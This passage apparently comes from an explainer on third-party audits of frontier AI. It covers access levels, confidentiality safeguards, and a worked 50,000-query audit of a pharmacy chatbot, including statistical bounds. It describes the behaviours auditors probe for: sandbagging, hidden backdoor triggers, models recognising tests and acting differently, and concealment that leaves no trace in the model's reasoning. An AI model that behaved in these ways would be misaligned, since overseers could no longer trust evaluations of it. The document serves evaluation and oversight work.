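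The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, covers outside evaluators more directly. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give them "appropriate" access, information and time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. For monitoring after release, signatories must provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards and the reasoning those versions produce. Evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, training data and earlier test results when the risk and the evaluation method require them. The code doesn't specify whether appropriate access includes log-probabilities, fine-tuning or activations.

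California's SB 53, the main US state law that Goyal and colleagues discuss, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. This requirement doesn't by itself let an auditor examine a model. The law also defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so few qualify, and the Hugging Face break-in did not. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add audit requirements for the leading AI companies.

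### Proposals for graded access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, which they believe match three standards in the Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
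| AL1 | API, raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, topics covered in training, safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling, filter scores | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large increases in ability |
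| AL3 | Activations, gradients, training towards a custom goal, full access to filters | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today without significant security risks. One weakness of fixed levels is that their order doesn't always match what an auditor needs most. An auditor who suspects deliberate underperformance may need to fine-tune the model, while one who suspects the model recognises tests may need activations from a single layer. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting developers mix levels. Goyal and colleagues would go further and specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

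Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic in question. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends fine-tuning access for models that customers can fine-tune. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, is more cautious. It describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to developers.

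### Costs, secrets and ways to protect them

Besides theft of the weights, developers worry that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. It therefore prefers to show this information to evaluators, who can then publish their evidence and conclusions.

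Deep access is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it considers pooled or government funding better. An evaluator who depends on the developer for both access and income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Testing through a public API is far cheaper, so a university or a journalist can do it without the developer's money.

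Access also does not guarantee that auditors can use it. The auditors in the UK game had the weights and still misjudged most of the models. Charnock and colleagues warn that extra information has less value if evaluators have no time to study it. An auditor may therefore learn more from a month with a model's raw reasoning than from a week with its activations.

Several arrangements can reduce the risk of leaks, the simplest being for auditors to work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, for settling disputes and for disclosing conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest practices from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts and staff screening.

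For remote work through the developer's servers, Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each evaluator needs, and a log of what each person opened or ran. This log protects the developer, but it also shows the developer what the auditor tested.

The auditor can also send code to the developer, which runs it and returns only the results. Goyal and colleagues reduced a layer's activations to 256 numbers per reply. A developer could run a similar probe on its own servers and return only the probability of a lie. However, the auditor would have to trust that the developer ran the right code on the right model. Goyal and colleagues note that many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single output, but an auditor who receives only a final score loses that protection.

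A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, could give both sides more assurance because it can run the auditor's code on the developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think privacy-preserving tools of this kind must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

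### Planning an audit with 50,000 queries

Suppose an auditor has 50,000 API queries to test whether the pharmacy assistant recommends dangerous doses. The auditor first asks the pharmacy for a large collection of real customer questions, with personal details removed. This requires no access to the model and makes the test much more representative of what customers ask, including questions about their pets. Real questions are also less likely to look like a test.

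The auditor might divide the budget like this:

| Purpose | Queries | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the failure rate | 30,000 | Draws questions at random from the collection and starts a new conversation for each |
| Searching for failures | 12,000 | Rewords risky questions and builds on the replies that come closest to a dangerous dose |
| Guessing triggers | 5,000 | Adds brand names, dates, slogans and known glitch tokens to ordinary questions |
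| Checking for changes | 3,000 | Collects ten replies to each of 25 prompts, then repeats this weekly for 11 weeks |

The first 250 replies in the last row become the reference for later checks. Those checks can show that the model has changed since the audit began, but not whether it was the declared model at the start. To check that, the auditor would need trusted replies from the declared version.

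An AI judge reads all the replies. To test it, a pharmacist writes 100 dangerous replies and mixes them in with safe ones. The judge catches 80, and the auditor assumes it catches 70% to allow for chance. If the judge flags 3% of the 30,000 replies to random questions, the pharmacist has 900 to read, which costs $900 at a dollar each. All 50,000 queries cost $500 at a cent each, so more queries would cost less than checking their results.

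Suppose the pharmacist finds no dangerous advice among the 900. With a judge that catches 70% of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.7 × 30,000), or one in 7,000. If the pharmacist's examples are easier to recognise than real failures, the true bound is higher.

If the developer is willing to provide one more signal, the auditor should probably ask first for the raw reasoning behind the 30,000 replies. METR and Apollo have already had this kind of access, and it reveals much less about the weights than activations do. It also helps the auditor test the bound's assumption that the assistant treats test questions like real ones. Suppose the reasoning mentions a test in 300 of the replies. The auditor can't assume that the assistant would have given those answers to customers. In the worst case, it would have failed on all 300, so the bound rises from one in 7,000 to slightly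 more than one in 100.

Reasoning that never mentions a test is weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The auditor could therefore next request activations from one layer near the output, or the results of a probe that the developer runs. Log-probabilities would be a lower priority if the assistant reasons before it answers. An auditor who mainly suspected a hidden ability would ask for fine-tuning first.

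If the developer refuses all these requests and the tests find nothing, "no dangerous advice in 50,000 tests" would be a misleading summary. It combines the random sample with searches that can't support a failure rate, and doesn't mention the judge's mistakes. A more accurate statement would be:

> The auditor drew 30,000 of last year's customer questions at random and sent them to the assistant through its public API in March. An AI judge that caught 80 of 100 known dangerous replies flagged 900 of the assistant's replies, and a pharmacist found none of those dangerous. If future questions are similar and the assistant doesn't behave differently when tested, the auditor is 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 7,000 recommends too high a dose. A separate search with 17,000 prompts found no failures, but it doesn't support an estimate of the failure rate. The auditor could not read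 the model's reasoning or activations, so it draws no conclusion about backdoors or concealed behaviour.

The statement applies only to the version the auditor tested. If a weekly check shows that the model has changed, the auditor needs a new random sample before repeating the figure of one in 7,000.
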